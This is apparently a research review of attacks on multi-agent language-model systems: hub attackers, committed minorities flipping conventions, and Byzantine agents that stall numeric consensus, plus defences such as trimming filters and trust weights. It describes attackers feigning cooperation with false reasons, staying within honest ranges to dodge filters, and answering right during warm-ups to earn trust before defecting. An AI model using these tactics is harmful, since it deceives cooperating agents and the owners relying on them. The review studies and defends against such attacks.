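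Probine and colleagues found that agents keep very little attachment to their starting beliefs, although the firmness defence assumes they keep some. They had groups of 30 agents post arguments about climate change, gun control and vaccines. They then fitted a formula with separate weights for an agent's current opinion, its starting opinion, its neighbours' opinions and a built-in opinion shared by all copies of the model. The weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of that opinion. The weight on the built-in opinion was between 0.17 and 0.37.

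A separate program calculated their agents' opinions by measuring how similar each post was to a text in favour of the position and to one against it. The agents did not report their own beliefs, so the weak attachment to starting beliefs was not caused by asking models for probabilities, although it could partly reflect how the program scores text.

These weights allow a rough estimate of how much an attacker at the hub could influence a leaf. A leaf receives opinions only from the hub, so the attacker's share of the leaf's final opinion is the neighbour weight divided by the sum of the neighbour, starting and built-in weights. For Gemma 3 on gun control, that is 0.165 / (0.165 + 0.002 + 0.172), or 49%. The other fitted weights give the following shares.

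| Model | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 21% | 49% | 4% |
| Qwen3 | 33% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5% | 1% | 11% |

The attacker's share stays below one half in every case, and for Llama 3.1 it is negligible. But nearly all the resistance comes from the built-in opinion, which may be wrong. The estimate may be too low for a determined attacker, because Probine and colleagues measured the pull of ordinary agents, not one that argues with each peer.

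The advice to reduce the attacker's weight still holds after this change to the formula, and the hub still has an advantage. The advice to make agents firmer needs more care, because reminding an agent of its first position seems to do little on its own. Abedini and colleagues got results by telling agents exactly when they were allowed to change their minds. Tying an agent to a verified database may work better still, but neither study tested this.

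### Influence that changes with the question

To use the formula's thresholds, a designer must know how susceptible the agents are. Bause and colleagues found that γ, α and the influence weights vary widely from one question to the next, so a designer can't rely on a single value for all questions. They studied fully connected groups of five agents over five rounds, using GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen2.5 models. Some of the variation may be noise, because the formula for five agents has 25 adjustable numbers and each short discussion provides limited data to estimate them.

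Bause and colleagues compare such a group to a mixture of experts, a system in which the question determines which member has the most influence. In the agents' discussions, an agent's influence depended strongly on how confident it was compared with the others. They measured confidence by how unevenly an agent initially spread probability across the options. Confidence is 0 if the agent gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives a single option all of it. An agent that gives one of five options 0.80 and the others 0.05 each has a confidence of 0.52.

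A statistical model based on confidence and other features of the initial beliefs explained about 70% of the variation in influence. It also predicted whether an agent would be the most influential member with 90% accuracy, although always answering no would be right about 80% of the time in a group of five. Confident agents were also more likely to keep their answers, which may be why they gained influence. That explanation would fit Hussain and Nielbo's finding that a display of certainty does not make a message more persuasive.

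The agents usually reached agreement. Bause and colleagues call this unexpected, because under the formula stubborn members should keep some of their differences. The formula does allow agreement if only one member is stubborn. However small that member's γ is, the others eventually adopt its starting belief. A takeover works the same way, with an attacker in place of an honest agent. An honest agent's influence helps the group when the most stubborn member is also the most competent, and the study found that competence and influence tended to go together.

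An attacker could exploit this by appearing as confident as an expert on every question. Bause and colleagues did not test an attacker, but they warn that confident agents are not necessarily right. Because the parameters vary, a network that is safe on average may be unsafe on questions where the honest agents are unsure. A designer would have to measure susceptibility on many questions and plan for the questions where it is highest.

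### From multiple-choice tests to working systems

Multiple-choice questions may make an attack look easier or harder than it would be in practice. The agents in the CISPA experiment could not look up a fact or try a tool, as many working agents can. But the attacker had to defend a wrong answer that the researchers picked at random, while a real attacker could choose the most believable one. Attackers did somewhat better on CommonsenseQA, where the wrong options are plausible, than on ToolBench. At the hub, the average rates were 0.70 and 0.60.

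Self-reported probabilities are a problem for the fit but not for the attack success rate, which depends only on the answers the agents chose. The honest agents did abandon correct answers, even if the reported probabilities don't reflect what a model internally treats as likely.

The groups were also small and arranged in only two kinds of network. Abedini and colleagues take their results as a warning about systems in which a central agent directs the others, because these systems are star-shaped. But the central agent in such a system often assigns work instead of debating answers, and the operator usually chooses which agent fills that role. An outsider who adds an agent to an open network is more likely to start at the edge or as one peer among many. The rates of 0.24 and 0.33 are therefore a better guide to that threat than 0.65, which applies when the attacker already controls the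 centre.

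## How many unyielding agents it takes to change a convention

An attacker who can run one stubborn agent can often run several. Researchers measure how many it takes to change a group's convention with the naming game, in which agents try to choose the same name as each other and any name works. In experiments with language models and simulations built from them, the number has ranged from zero, because some conventions collapse by themselves, to nearly the whole group. It depends on the model, the name the group already uses, and how many of the group's conversations include a stubborn agent.

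### How the naming game works

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes conventions as behaviours whose value depends mostly on how widely people adopt them. On a crowded pavement, for example, it matters little whether people keep left or right as long as they all do the same.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, *Science Advances*, 2025) tests how such conventions form among language models. The study mostly uses groups of 24 agents and a pool of ten single-letter names. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a memory of its last five interactions, including both names and the points. The agents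 aren't told that they belong to a larger group or instructed to reach agreement across it.

Most of the first pairs fail to match, but agents learn quickly. In a version with only two names, Llama-3.1-70B agents repeated their name 99.4% of the time if their first interaction was a match and switched 97.3% of the time if it was not. Each match makes a name more common in the agents' memories, which makes further matches on it more likely, until every agent uses the same name. Groups of 200 also settled on one name, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

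### Overturning a settled name

Ashery and colleagues then tried to change established conventions. They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one of two names, Q or M, as if the group had long agreed on it. They next introduced a committed minority of agents that always used the other name. The convention counted as overturned once 95% of recent interactions were matches again. If the minority was too small, the group ended up with a mixture of names, with the committed agents still using theirs.

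All four models tended to settle on M when they started without memories, so M is the name they favour. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned each convention.

| Model | Group size | To replace Q with M | To replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
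| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The 2% figure represents a single agent and comes from only three runs. The agents in those runs remembered three interactions instead of five, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the others. Llama-3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. Moving Llama-2 from M to Q took 16 committed agents, which were no longer a minority. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times.

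### Why a favoured name is harder to overturn

Llama-3.1 agents had no initial preference for M, choosing it 50.8% of the time on their first move, when they had no memories. The preference appeared when they had mixed experiences. Agents that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while those that had failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45.1%. The extra choices of M produce more matches on M, which give more agents a reason to repeat it.

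Starting without memories, groups of both newer Llama models settled on M in all 40 runs. Claude groups did so in 26 of 40. Claude was the only model that needed the same number of committed agents to change the convention in either direction.

Small differences in how readily agents switch can change the critical number a great deal. Suppose ordinary agents adopt a new name only when at least k of their last five partners have used it. Let c be the committed share of a large group, and y the chance that a random partner uses the new name. The spread stops when

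y = c + (1 − c) × F(y)

where F(y) is the probability that at least k of five partners used the new name. If c is small, the equation has a solution well below 1, and most agents keep the old name. Above a critical value of c, the only solution is y = 1, which means that everyone has switched. With k = 3, a committed share of 15% leads the other agents to use the new name only about 6% of the time, but a share of 17% converts them all.

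| Recent partners who must use the new name | Critical committed share |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 17% |
| 4 of 5 | 40% |
| 5 of 5 | 80% |

Language models don't follow such a strict rule, so these aren't forecasts. But a model that needs two reminders to adopt M and four to adopt Q would be easy to move in one direction and hard to move in the other, much like Llama-3.1.

### Why the human figure of 25% does not carry over

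The best-known figure for people is 25% of the group, from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the researchers paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a name, then had confederates push for a different one. The confederates changed the name when they made up at least 25% of the group and failed when they were fewer.

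Even for people, the 25% figure comes from one setting. Centola and colleagues expected it to vary with the situation. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites later experiments in which researchers predicted the tipping point from measurable features of the group. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates of 10% to 40%, and studies of real linguistic and social change in which as few as 0.3% were enough.

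Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared language models with the human result. The test used 12 small open models in groups of 24, with committed minorities of 10% to 40%. Seven models had a measurable tipping point, but none fell in the human range, which Bin Tareaf puts at 21% to 25%. Two tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more. Two other models kept their convention even against a minority of 40%. These thresholds are approximate because Bin Tareaf tested only certain minority sizes.

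One likely reason for the difference is that copies of a model share the same habits, while people in an experiment have different ones. In five of Bin Tareaf's models, both agents chose the first name in the list in all of the first twenty interactions. When each agent saw the names in a different order, these groups took longer but still settled on a single name. It is easier for an attacker to promote a name that every copy already favours than one they all avoid.

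The models may also be reproducing descriptions of the naming game from their training data. When Ashery and colleagues repeated their tests of how conventions form, using reworded instructions and random strings as names, groups still favoured some names over others. That makes simple recall less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Group size also matters. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a way to study very large groups with little computation. When agents choose between two words and remember five interactions, an agent's memory can take only 1,365 different forms. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for each form, then let simulated agents choose with the same probabilities. The simulations closely matched groups of live models.

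In small groups, early luck could make either word win. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The favoured word also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", groups based on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". An attacker therefore can't tell which convention is fragile without knowing which model the agents use.

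### Well-connected agents need fewer allies

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (October 2026) placed simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. The simulations used the recorded choices of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, with eleven word pairs and 10,000 agents in each attack.

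To find the critical share, they started with the whole group agreeing on one word, committed a fixed share of the agents to the other, and ran the simulation 200 times. The critical share is the smallest that flips the group in at least half of the runs. They repeatedly halved the search range until they had located the critical share to within one percentage point. For example, if a 10% share flipped the group in 30 runs and a 20% share in 180, the next test would use 15%.

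On the most uneven network, agents had 8.6 connections on average. About half had four or five, while the best-connected 2.5% averaged 55. The second column of the table shows the median critical share for three ways of placing the committed agents. The third shows the committed agents' share of all places in conversations, calculated from the numbers of connections.

| Committed agents | Critical share of agents | Share of places in conversations |
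|---|---|---|
| The best connected | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Chosen at random | 16.0% | 16% |
| The least connected | 34.9% | about 17% |

An attacker therefore needs about 260 of the best-connected agents, 1,600 random ones or 3,490 of the least connected. But in each case the committed agents fill about a sixth of the places in conversations, which suggests that their number matters mainly because it determines how often the others hear the new word. Well-connected agents need fewer allies because each takes part in more conversations. The hub in the belief networks of Abedini and colleagues was powerful for a different reason, which was that the leaves could hear no other agent.

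On a more even network, the median critical shares were closer together, at 6.4% for the best-connected agents, 12.8% for random ones and 15.4% for the least connected. In every condition, the critical share for the best-connected agents was no higher than for random ones, and the share for random ones was no higher than for the least connected.

The model still made a large difference. The next table compares a fully connected group with a sparse network where each agent has four fixed neighbours. The committed agents are chosen at random, and the figures are medians over the word pairs. The last two columns apply when the group has settled on the word it does not favour.

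| Model | Favoured word, fully connected | Favoured word, four neighbours | Other word, fully connected | Other word, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups were clearly easier to overturn on the sparse network, so a test in which any agent can meet any other would overstate their safety. The opposite was true for Llama and its favoured word. Some results were also far from the medians. Some Llama conventions collapsed without an attack, while in QwQ-32B groups, three word pairs each had one word that could be overturned only when about 99% of the agents were unyielding.

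### Groups that stay changed after the attackers leave

Once a committed minority has converted a group, attackers could probably withdraw those agents without undoing the change, at least with some models. In Ashery and colleagues' tests without committed agents, groups kept whichever name they had been given, even the one they didn't favour, for three of the four models.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of withdrawal with opinions instead of names. The study used nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 model, and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of the other agents' current opinions, without reasons, and chose which opinion in the pair to support. The agents had no memory.

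A single formula described the choices of almost every model:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

P is the probability that an agent supports the first opinion. The balance of opinion, m, runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to 1, when everyone supports the first. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, h is its built-in preference, and tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

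Suppose 50 ordinary agents with β = 2 have settled on the second opinion, and stubborn supporters of the first join them. If the ordinary agents have no built-in preference, the formula gives a tipping point of about ten stubborn agents. If they lean slightly towards the first opinion (h = 0.1), six are enough, and if they lean equally towards the second, it takes fifteen.

In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that had agreed on a question about gender classification. The group changed sides and stayed there after the stubborn agents left. When 225 stubborn agents simply listed their opinion against renewable energy, the group switched but returned to its original view after they left. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that groups could get stuck on the side they don't favour for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma and Gemini, and about 30% with the OpenAI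 model. In some cases, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to move it to that side.

### Persistence without an argument

In the naming game, a committed agent sends only a name. An attacker who can register many agents can therefore change the convention by having them keep sending the same name, without making a persuasive argument. Passaro and colleagues describe the number of agents needed as a measure of the system's "social attack surface".

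In an open network, the difficulty of the attack depends on how many agents the attacker must add. To make up 2% of a group with 100 honest members takes about 2 extra agents, 16% takes 19, 25% takes 33, and 67% takes about 200. The number of agents needed rises faster than their share because each new agent also enlarges the group. An attacker can use fewer agents by giving them more connections. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority can also seem larger by posting more, since agents respond to the opinions they see rather than to the number of members who hold them. Limiting the number of accounts would therefore do little without also limiting how much of the conversation one owner's agents could produce.

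These thresholds do not apply directly to a debate about facts, because the naming game leaves out reasons, evidence and a correct answer. Q and M are equally good names, so a group loses nothing once everyone has switched from one to the other. In a debate, an honest agent may know or be able to check the right answer, which could raise the number of attackers needed, but the attackers can also argue, which could lower it.

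The game's incentives do not explain why the smallest minorities can change the convention either. If a share y of an agent's partners use the new name, choosing it earns 150y − 50 points on average, and keeping the old one earns 100 − 150y, so switching earns more only when y is above one half. In a group that tips at 2% or 16%, the agents are also reacting to a few recent encounters and to preferences they share. A longer memory might make them harder to sway.

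## Agents that block agreement on a number, and a filter against them

If agents must agree before they can act, an attacker can harm the group just by preventing agreement, even if it persuades no one. Researchers study this with games in which agents start with different numbers and try to agree on one. Small language models often fail even without an attacker, and attackers make failure much more common. A simple filter that hides the highest and lowest numbers has restored agreement almost completely, but only in small trials against attackers that were easy to filter out.

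### The first number game

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, gave each agent a random number between 0 and 100 and asked the group to agree on one number. In every round, each agent read the others' numbers, briefly explained its reasoning and chose its next number. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and were not told which method to use. Most often, they moved to the average of all the current numbers. Over 2,400 games with two to eight agents, the final numbers centred on the average of the starting numbers, and they varied less in larger groups.

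The researchers then gave some agents a personality. A stubborn agent preferred to keep its own number, and a suggestible one preferred to switch to another agent's number. In pairs, the outcome depended on the combination of personalities.

| Pair | What typically happened |
|---|---|
| One stubborn, one suggestible | The suggestible agent moved to the stubborn agent's number |
| Both stubborn | Both stayed put, though one sometimes gave in slowly |
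| Both suggestible | They could keep swapping numbers and never meet |

Two suggestible agents at 20 and 80, for example, might swap numbers and then swap back. Groups of ten suggestible agents usually avoided this because each agent moved to where most of the others were. When several of the ten were stubborn, the group could split into two clusters, with neither moving toward the other.

A single stubborn agent therefore gave the others a fixed number to agree on. Deadlock required at least two agents that held out for different numbers, or a pair that both yielded. Chen and colleagues illustrate these patterns with individual games and don't report how often each occurred. Stubborn personalities don't guarantee deadlock. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, three stubborn GPT-4o agents still agreed in 90% of the games without an attacker.

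### Failure without an attacker

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) of ETH Zurich used a stricter version of the game in *Can AI Agents Agree?*. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave its reasons, and then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when at least two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

The researchers counted a game as a valid agreement only if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. They recorded an invalid result if the group stopped without meeting both conditions, and no agreement if time ran out. These rules exclude most of the compromises that Chen and colleagues' agents made. Two agents that start at 10 and 20 can't meet at 15, so one has to adopt the other's number.

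Without any attackers, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in valid agreement. The table breaks this figure down.

| Games without attackers | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions mention possible attackers | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions don't mention possible attackers | 75.4% |

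A warning about attackers can therefore do harm when there are none. Amayuelas and colleagues found that a similar warning generally improved accuracy in debates with a real adversary, so a designer has to weigh that benefit against slower and less frequent agreement in ordinary use. The ETH comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the agents that received no warning were also told that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another.

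The overall figure is low largely because of the smaller model. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) asked agents to choose between two equally good options and found that more capable models can agree in much larger groups. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. The paper estimates that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

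A large group can stay divided even if every member is willing to join the majority, because the members can't tell which side has it. According to a reanalysis in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), agents recognised a three-to-one majority in groups of any size, but became worse at recognising a narrow majority as the group grew.

### What happens when attackers join

Berdoz and colleagues next added attackers to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. They call the attackers Byzantine agents, a term from distributed computing for participants that may behave in any way, including against the group. The attackers were told to stop the honest agents from agreeing while appearing cooperative. They could propose any number, change it every round and give false reasons, but they could not send different messages to different agents, impersonate another agent or block messages.

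Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the share of valid agreements. Berdoz and colleagues report that games ran out of time in many of the settings with one to four attackers. The attackers mostly damaged liveness, a system's ability to finish its task, and seldom led the group to a corrupted value.

Every agent in this game sees the same proposals, so honest agents that always moved to the average would agree after one round, though attackers could still change the number they agreed on. Language models can stall because they may choose different numbers to settle on after seeing the same proposals.

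The rules may have caused some of the timeouts. Stopping requires a two-thirds vote, so when three or four attackers vote to continue, all eight honest agents must vote to stop. The honest agents' instructions also conflicted. Under one part, they could win only if every agent proposed the same number, but under another, it was fine if malicious agents never agreed. An honest agent that followed the first part literally would keep voting to continue as long as an attacker disagreed, even after all the honest agents had settled on a number.

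An agent that never changes its number is a special case of a Byzantine agent, and the ETH experiment didn't test it separately. It might be less effective at preventing agreement than an attacker that keeps changing its number, because the other agents could all adopt the fixed number, as the suggestible agent did in Chen and colleagues' pairs. Under the ETH rules, such an agreement would usually be invalid, because the attacker's number need not be one that an honest agent started with. If only some of the honest agents adopted it, the group would remain divided.

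### Why a stalled group does not prove an attack

Games without an attacker fail so often that a failure is only weak evidence of an attacker. Suppose one group in ten contains an attacker, attacked groups always fail, and other groups fail 40.9% of the time, as Qwen3-14B groups did when their instructions mentioned attackers. Out of 100 groups, 10 would fail with an attacker and about 37 without one, so only about a fifth of the failed groups would contain an attacker.

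Newer and more capable models also fail to agree in some settings, depending on what they are allowed to tell each other. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families on a staffing problem. Each of four agents knew one private fact about the coming week and estimated how many workers each of three roles would need. Gao counted the group as agreeing if, after ten rounds, its members' estimates for each role differed by no more than one worker.

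| What the agents shared | Agreement, combining separate facts | Agreement, reconciling overlapping facts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates with explanations | 92.9% | 41.7% |
| Estimates only | 8.8% | 15.8% |
| Estimates with a fixed sentence containing no facts | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The second task had six agents, whose facts included two descriptions of the same contract and another contract that had been cancelled. Gao never asked the agents to agree, so these figures show how far their views converged on their own. In 30% of the second task's games with explanations, the group's median estimate was accurate even though the agents still disagreed. A system that took the median would have had a good answer in those games, while one that waited for agreement would have had none.

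Agents can also deadlock on questions without numerical answers. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had twelve agents play the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The agents reached a unanimous verdict in only one of 18 runs. With GPT-4o, about one vote changed per run on average. In most runs, the jurors' roles included an initial vote, but five of the six runs without assigned votes also ended in deadlock. In such a group, an agent's refusal to change its vote doesn't identify it as the culprit, because nearly all the agents refuse.

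GPT-4o changed its votes less often than Llama-4-Scout, and Ersoz attributes this rigidity to heavier training on human feedback. The experiment can't establish that the training is the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways and each condition had only three runs.

Forcing a stalled group to agree has its own risks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of ordinary debates. Among those it compared, 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones showed premature agreement. Some groups also kept changing their answer from round to round. Putting one agent in charge reduced this oscillation but did not significantly reduce the overall failure rate.

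### How many attackers a group can tolerate in theory

Computer scientists worked out the limits of agreement long before language models existed. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a fully connected group of N agents can guarantee exact agreement despite B Byzantine agents if and only if

N ≥ 3B + 1

A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one Byzantine agent, seven to tolerate two, and ten to tolerate three. The result assumes that messages arrive reliably and that every agent knows who sent each one.

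Three agents aren't enough when one of them may be lying. Suppose Ann tells Bob that her number is 10, but Carl tells Bob that she gave him 40. Bob can't tell whether Ann told them different numbers or Carl is lying about what she said. Adding a fourth agent, Dana, lets the honest agents agree. If Ann is honest, Dana also reports 10, and Bob can ignore Carl. If Ann is the liar, the other three are honest and can share what she told each of them. They then apply the same rule to the same three reports, so they reach the same conclusion.

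By this bound, the eight honest agents in the ETH experiment could have tolerated three attackers but not four. Their task was easier than the one in the theorem, because the attackers had to send everyone the same message. But the theorem only shows that a procedure for reaching agreement exists, and language models exchanging proposals don't necessarily follow it.

### How the trimming filter works

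In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether a classical procedure could help language models agree on a number. Before an agent chooses its next number, a filter removes the f highest and f lowest numbers from the previous round. The designer sets f to the largest number of attackers the group should withstand.

Suppose five honest agents propose 12, 14, 15, 15 and 17, and two attackers propose 50. The result depends on f.

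| f | Numbers that remain | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 14, 15, 15, 17, 50, 50 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 14, 15, 15, 17, 50 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 15, 15, 17 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 15 | 15.0 |

If f is at least the number of attackers, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest proposals. The example has two attackers, so at most two numbers can be above the highest honest one, and the filter removes the top two. The same reasoning applies to the lowest numbers. The filter works without identifying the attackers, but it also removes some honest numbers.

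The filter also prevents stubborn agents from gradually pulling the honest agents toward their number. Without the filter, if the honest agents average all seven numbers and the attackers stay at 50, the honest agents reach 24.7 after one round, 31.9 after two and 43.4 after five, and they keep approaching 50. With the filter set to f = 2, they agree on 15.7 after the first round and stay there, because the filter removes both attackers' numbers every time.

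### Tests with language models

Anand and Pappas used 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and added different numbers of Byzantine agents. The agents had a fixed number of rounds to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, and they saw only the proposals from the previous round, without any reasons. Any number counted as a valid agreement if all the honest agents held it at the end, so the rules were more lenient than in the ETH game.

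By the classical bound, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven attackers, but without the filter, the groups often failed with far fewer. With six attackers, every game failed, whether it lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With the filter, the groups agreed in nearly 100% of games.

The filter kept working even when there were more attackers than the theorem's bound allows. This is consistent with the theorem, which proves only that some attack can defeat any procedure beyond the bound. The attackers in the experiment were not sophisticated enough to mount such an attack.

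A designer rarely knows how many attackers to expect, so Anand and Pappas also tested a filter configured for six attackers against fewer than six.

| Actual attackers | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with f = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Setting f too high caused no failures in these games, which makes the filter more practical. The result without attackers also suggests that the filter does more than remove malicious proposals. With 15 agents and f = 6, only three numbers remain, all from the middle of the range. Small models may agree more easily when they choose from a short list of similar numbers.

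The filter helped less in a network where agents received numbers only from their neighbours and each agent filtered those numbers itself. Even without the filter, groups often agreed with up to four attackers, the most this network can tolerate in theory, so there was little room for improvement.

### Where the filter may fail

The evidence comes from few games. Each percentage in the table above is based on ten games, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, at the 95% confidence level. The main comparison used 30 games per setting. All of these games used the same small model.

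The attackers were also easy to catch because they were told to push the honest agents towards the top or bottom of the range and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range. In the seven-agent example, if two attackers propose 12 instead of 50, trimming leaves 12, 14 and 15, with a mean of 13.7. The filter limits how far attackers can move the result but doesn't stop them from moving it. They might also keep language models from settling on a number by switching between plausible ones. In Ju and colleagues' version of Chen and colleagues' game, a trained attacker cut agreement from 45.8% to 14.0%, and trimming raised it to only 23.3%.

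Attackers that send reasons as well as numbers may be harder to stop. The agents in Anand and Pappas's experiment exchanged only numbers, so the attackers could not argue. A filter that hid an extreme number would also achieve little if the message sent with it still reached the other agents.

When the number has a correct value, trimming can remove the best answer. In Gao's first staffing task, every private fact about some roles pointed in the same direction, so the correct number of workers lay outside the range of the initial estimates. Agents that only averaged the trimmed estimates could never reach it. If an agent combined the facts and proposed the correct number, the filter would remove its proposal as an outlier.

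The filter cannot work on answers without a numerical order, because an agent choosing between three software tools or three diagnoses has no highest and lowest option to remove. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea by having each agent score its own answer and those it receives from 0 to 1 for how likely each is to be correct. The agent discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and uses the rest to revise its answer. Like f, F is the number of unreliable neighbours the agent should withstand.

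The filter was tested on problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest for students, with four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three attackers. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3% of the problems. With an earlier method that relied on each agent's stated confidence, the majority was right on only 10.0%, because the attackers claimed to be completely certain. But the honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion began, so they would have done better to ignore all messages.

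Discussion was more useful in groups of mixed ability. In one type of network, with four stronger Qwen agents, two weaker ones and one attacker, the scoring filter raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 43% to 60% for the weaker agents and from 68% to 71% for the stronger ones. The attackers in these experiments only repeated answers from a weak model and didn't try to persuade anyone. The method also depends on how well each agent can judge an answer. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and remain wrong even when its neighbours are reliable.

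## Giving each agent influence according to its record

The scoring filter of Lee and colleagues relies on each agent to judge the answers it receives, so it fails when an agent judges badly. Abedini and colleagues instead have the system's owner check some of the agents' answers against known solutions and tell the group how far to trust each member. This lowers w, the attention the attacker receives, while still letting the honest agents influence one another. Against an attacker that was wrong from the start, the best version of this defence cut the attack success rate to 0.05 or less on four of the five models tested. But an attacker that first earned a good score could mislead the group far more easily than it could with no defence.

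### Three ways to set a trust weight

The owner scores only the answers that agents give before the discussion, because later ones may already reflect other agents' influence. During the discussion, each message is labeled with its sender's trust weight, a number from 0 to 1. The agents have instructions to rank their peers by weight, add up the weights behind each option, and follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority. They can't see or change their own weights.

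The honest agents still read the attacker's full argument, and no program enforces the weights, so the defence works only if they follow the instruction to discount that argument.

In the warm-up version, the agents first answer ten questions that don't count towards the test. Each agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy on these questions and stays fixed from then on.

| Warm-up answers right | Trust weight |
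|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.00 |

Squaring accuracy widens the gap between reliable and unreliable agents. It also widens gaps caused by luck, which can be large with only ten questions. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of getting six or fewer right, which would give it a weight of 0.36 or less.

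In the second version, all agents start at 0.5, and the owner checks a random 20% of the real questions. After each check, the weight changes as follows:

smoothed error = 0.8 × previous smoothed error + 0.2 × (result − trust weight)

new trust weight = trust weight + 0.4 × smoothed error

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the weight always stays between 0 and 1. The smoothing keeps a single mistake from ruining an agent's score, but it also slows the response to an attacker.

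The third version sets the weights with a warm-up and then updates them with random checks. The table shows three agents over the course of their checks. The agent in the last column answered every warm-up question correctly and has been wrong ever since.

| Questions checked | Always wrong, starts at 0.5 | Always right, starts at 0.5 | Always wrong, starts at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
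| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Because the owner checks only one question in five, seven checks take about 35 questions.

### Results against a simple and a patient attacker

The next table gives the attack success rates for two kinds of attacker. The simple attacker defends wrong answers from the beginning. The patient attacker gives right answers during the warm-up and wrong ones afterwards.

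| Model | No defence | Simple attacker, random checks | Simple attacker, warm-up | Patient attacker, warm-up | Patient attacker, warm-up and random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
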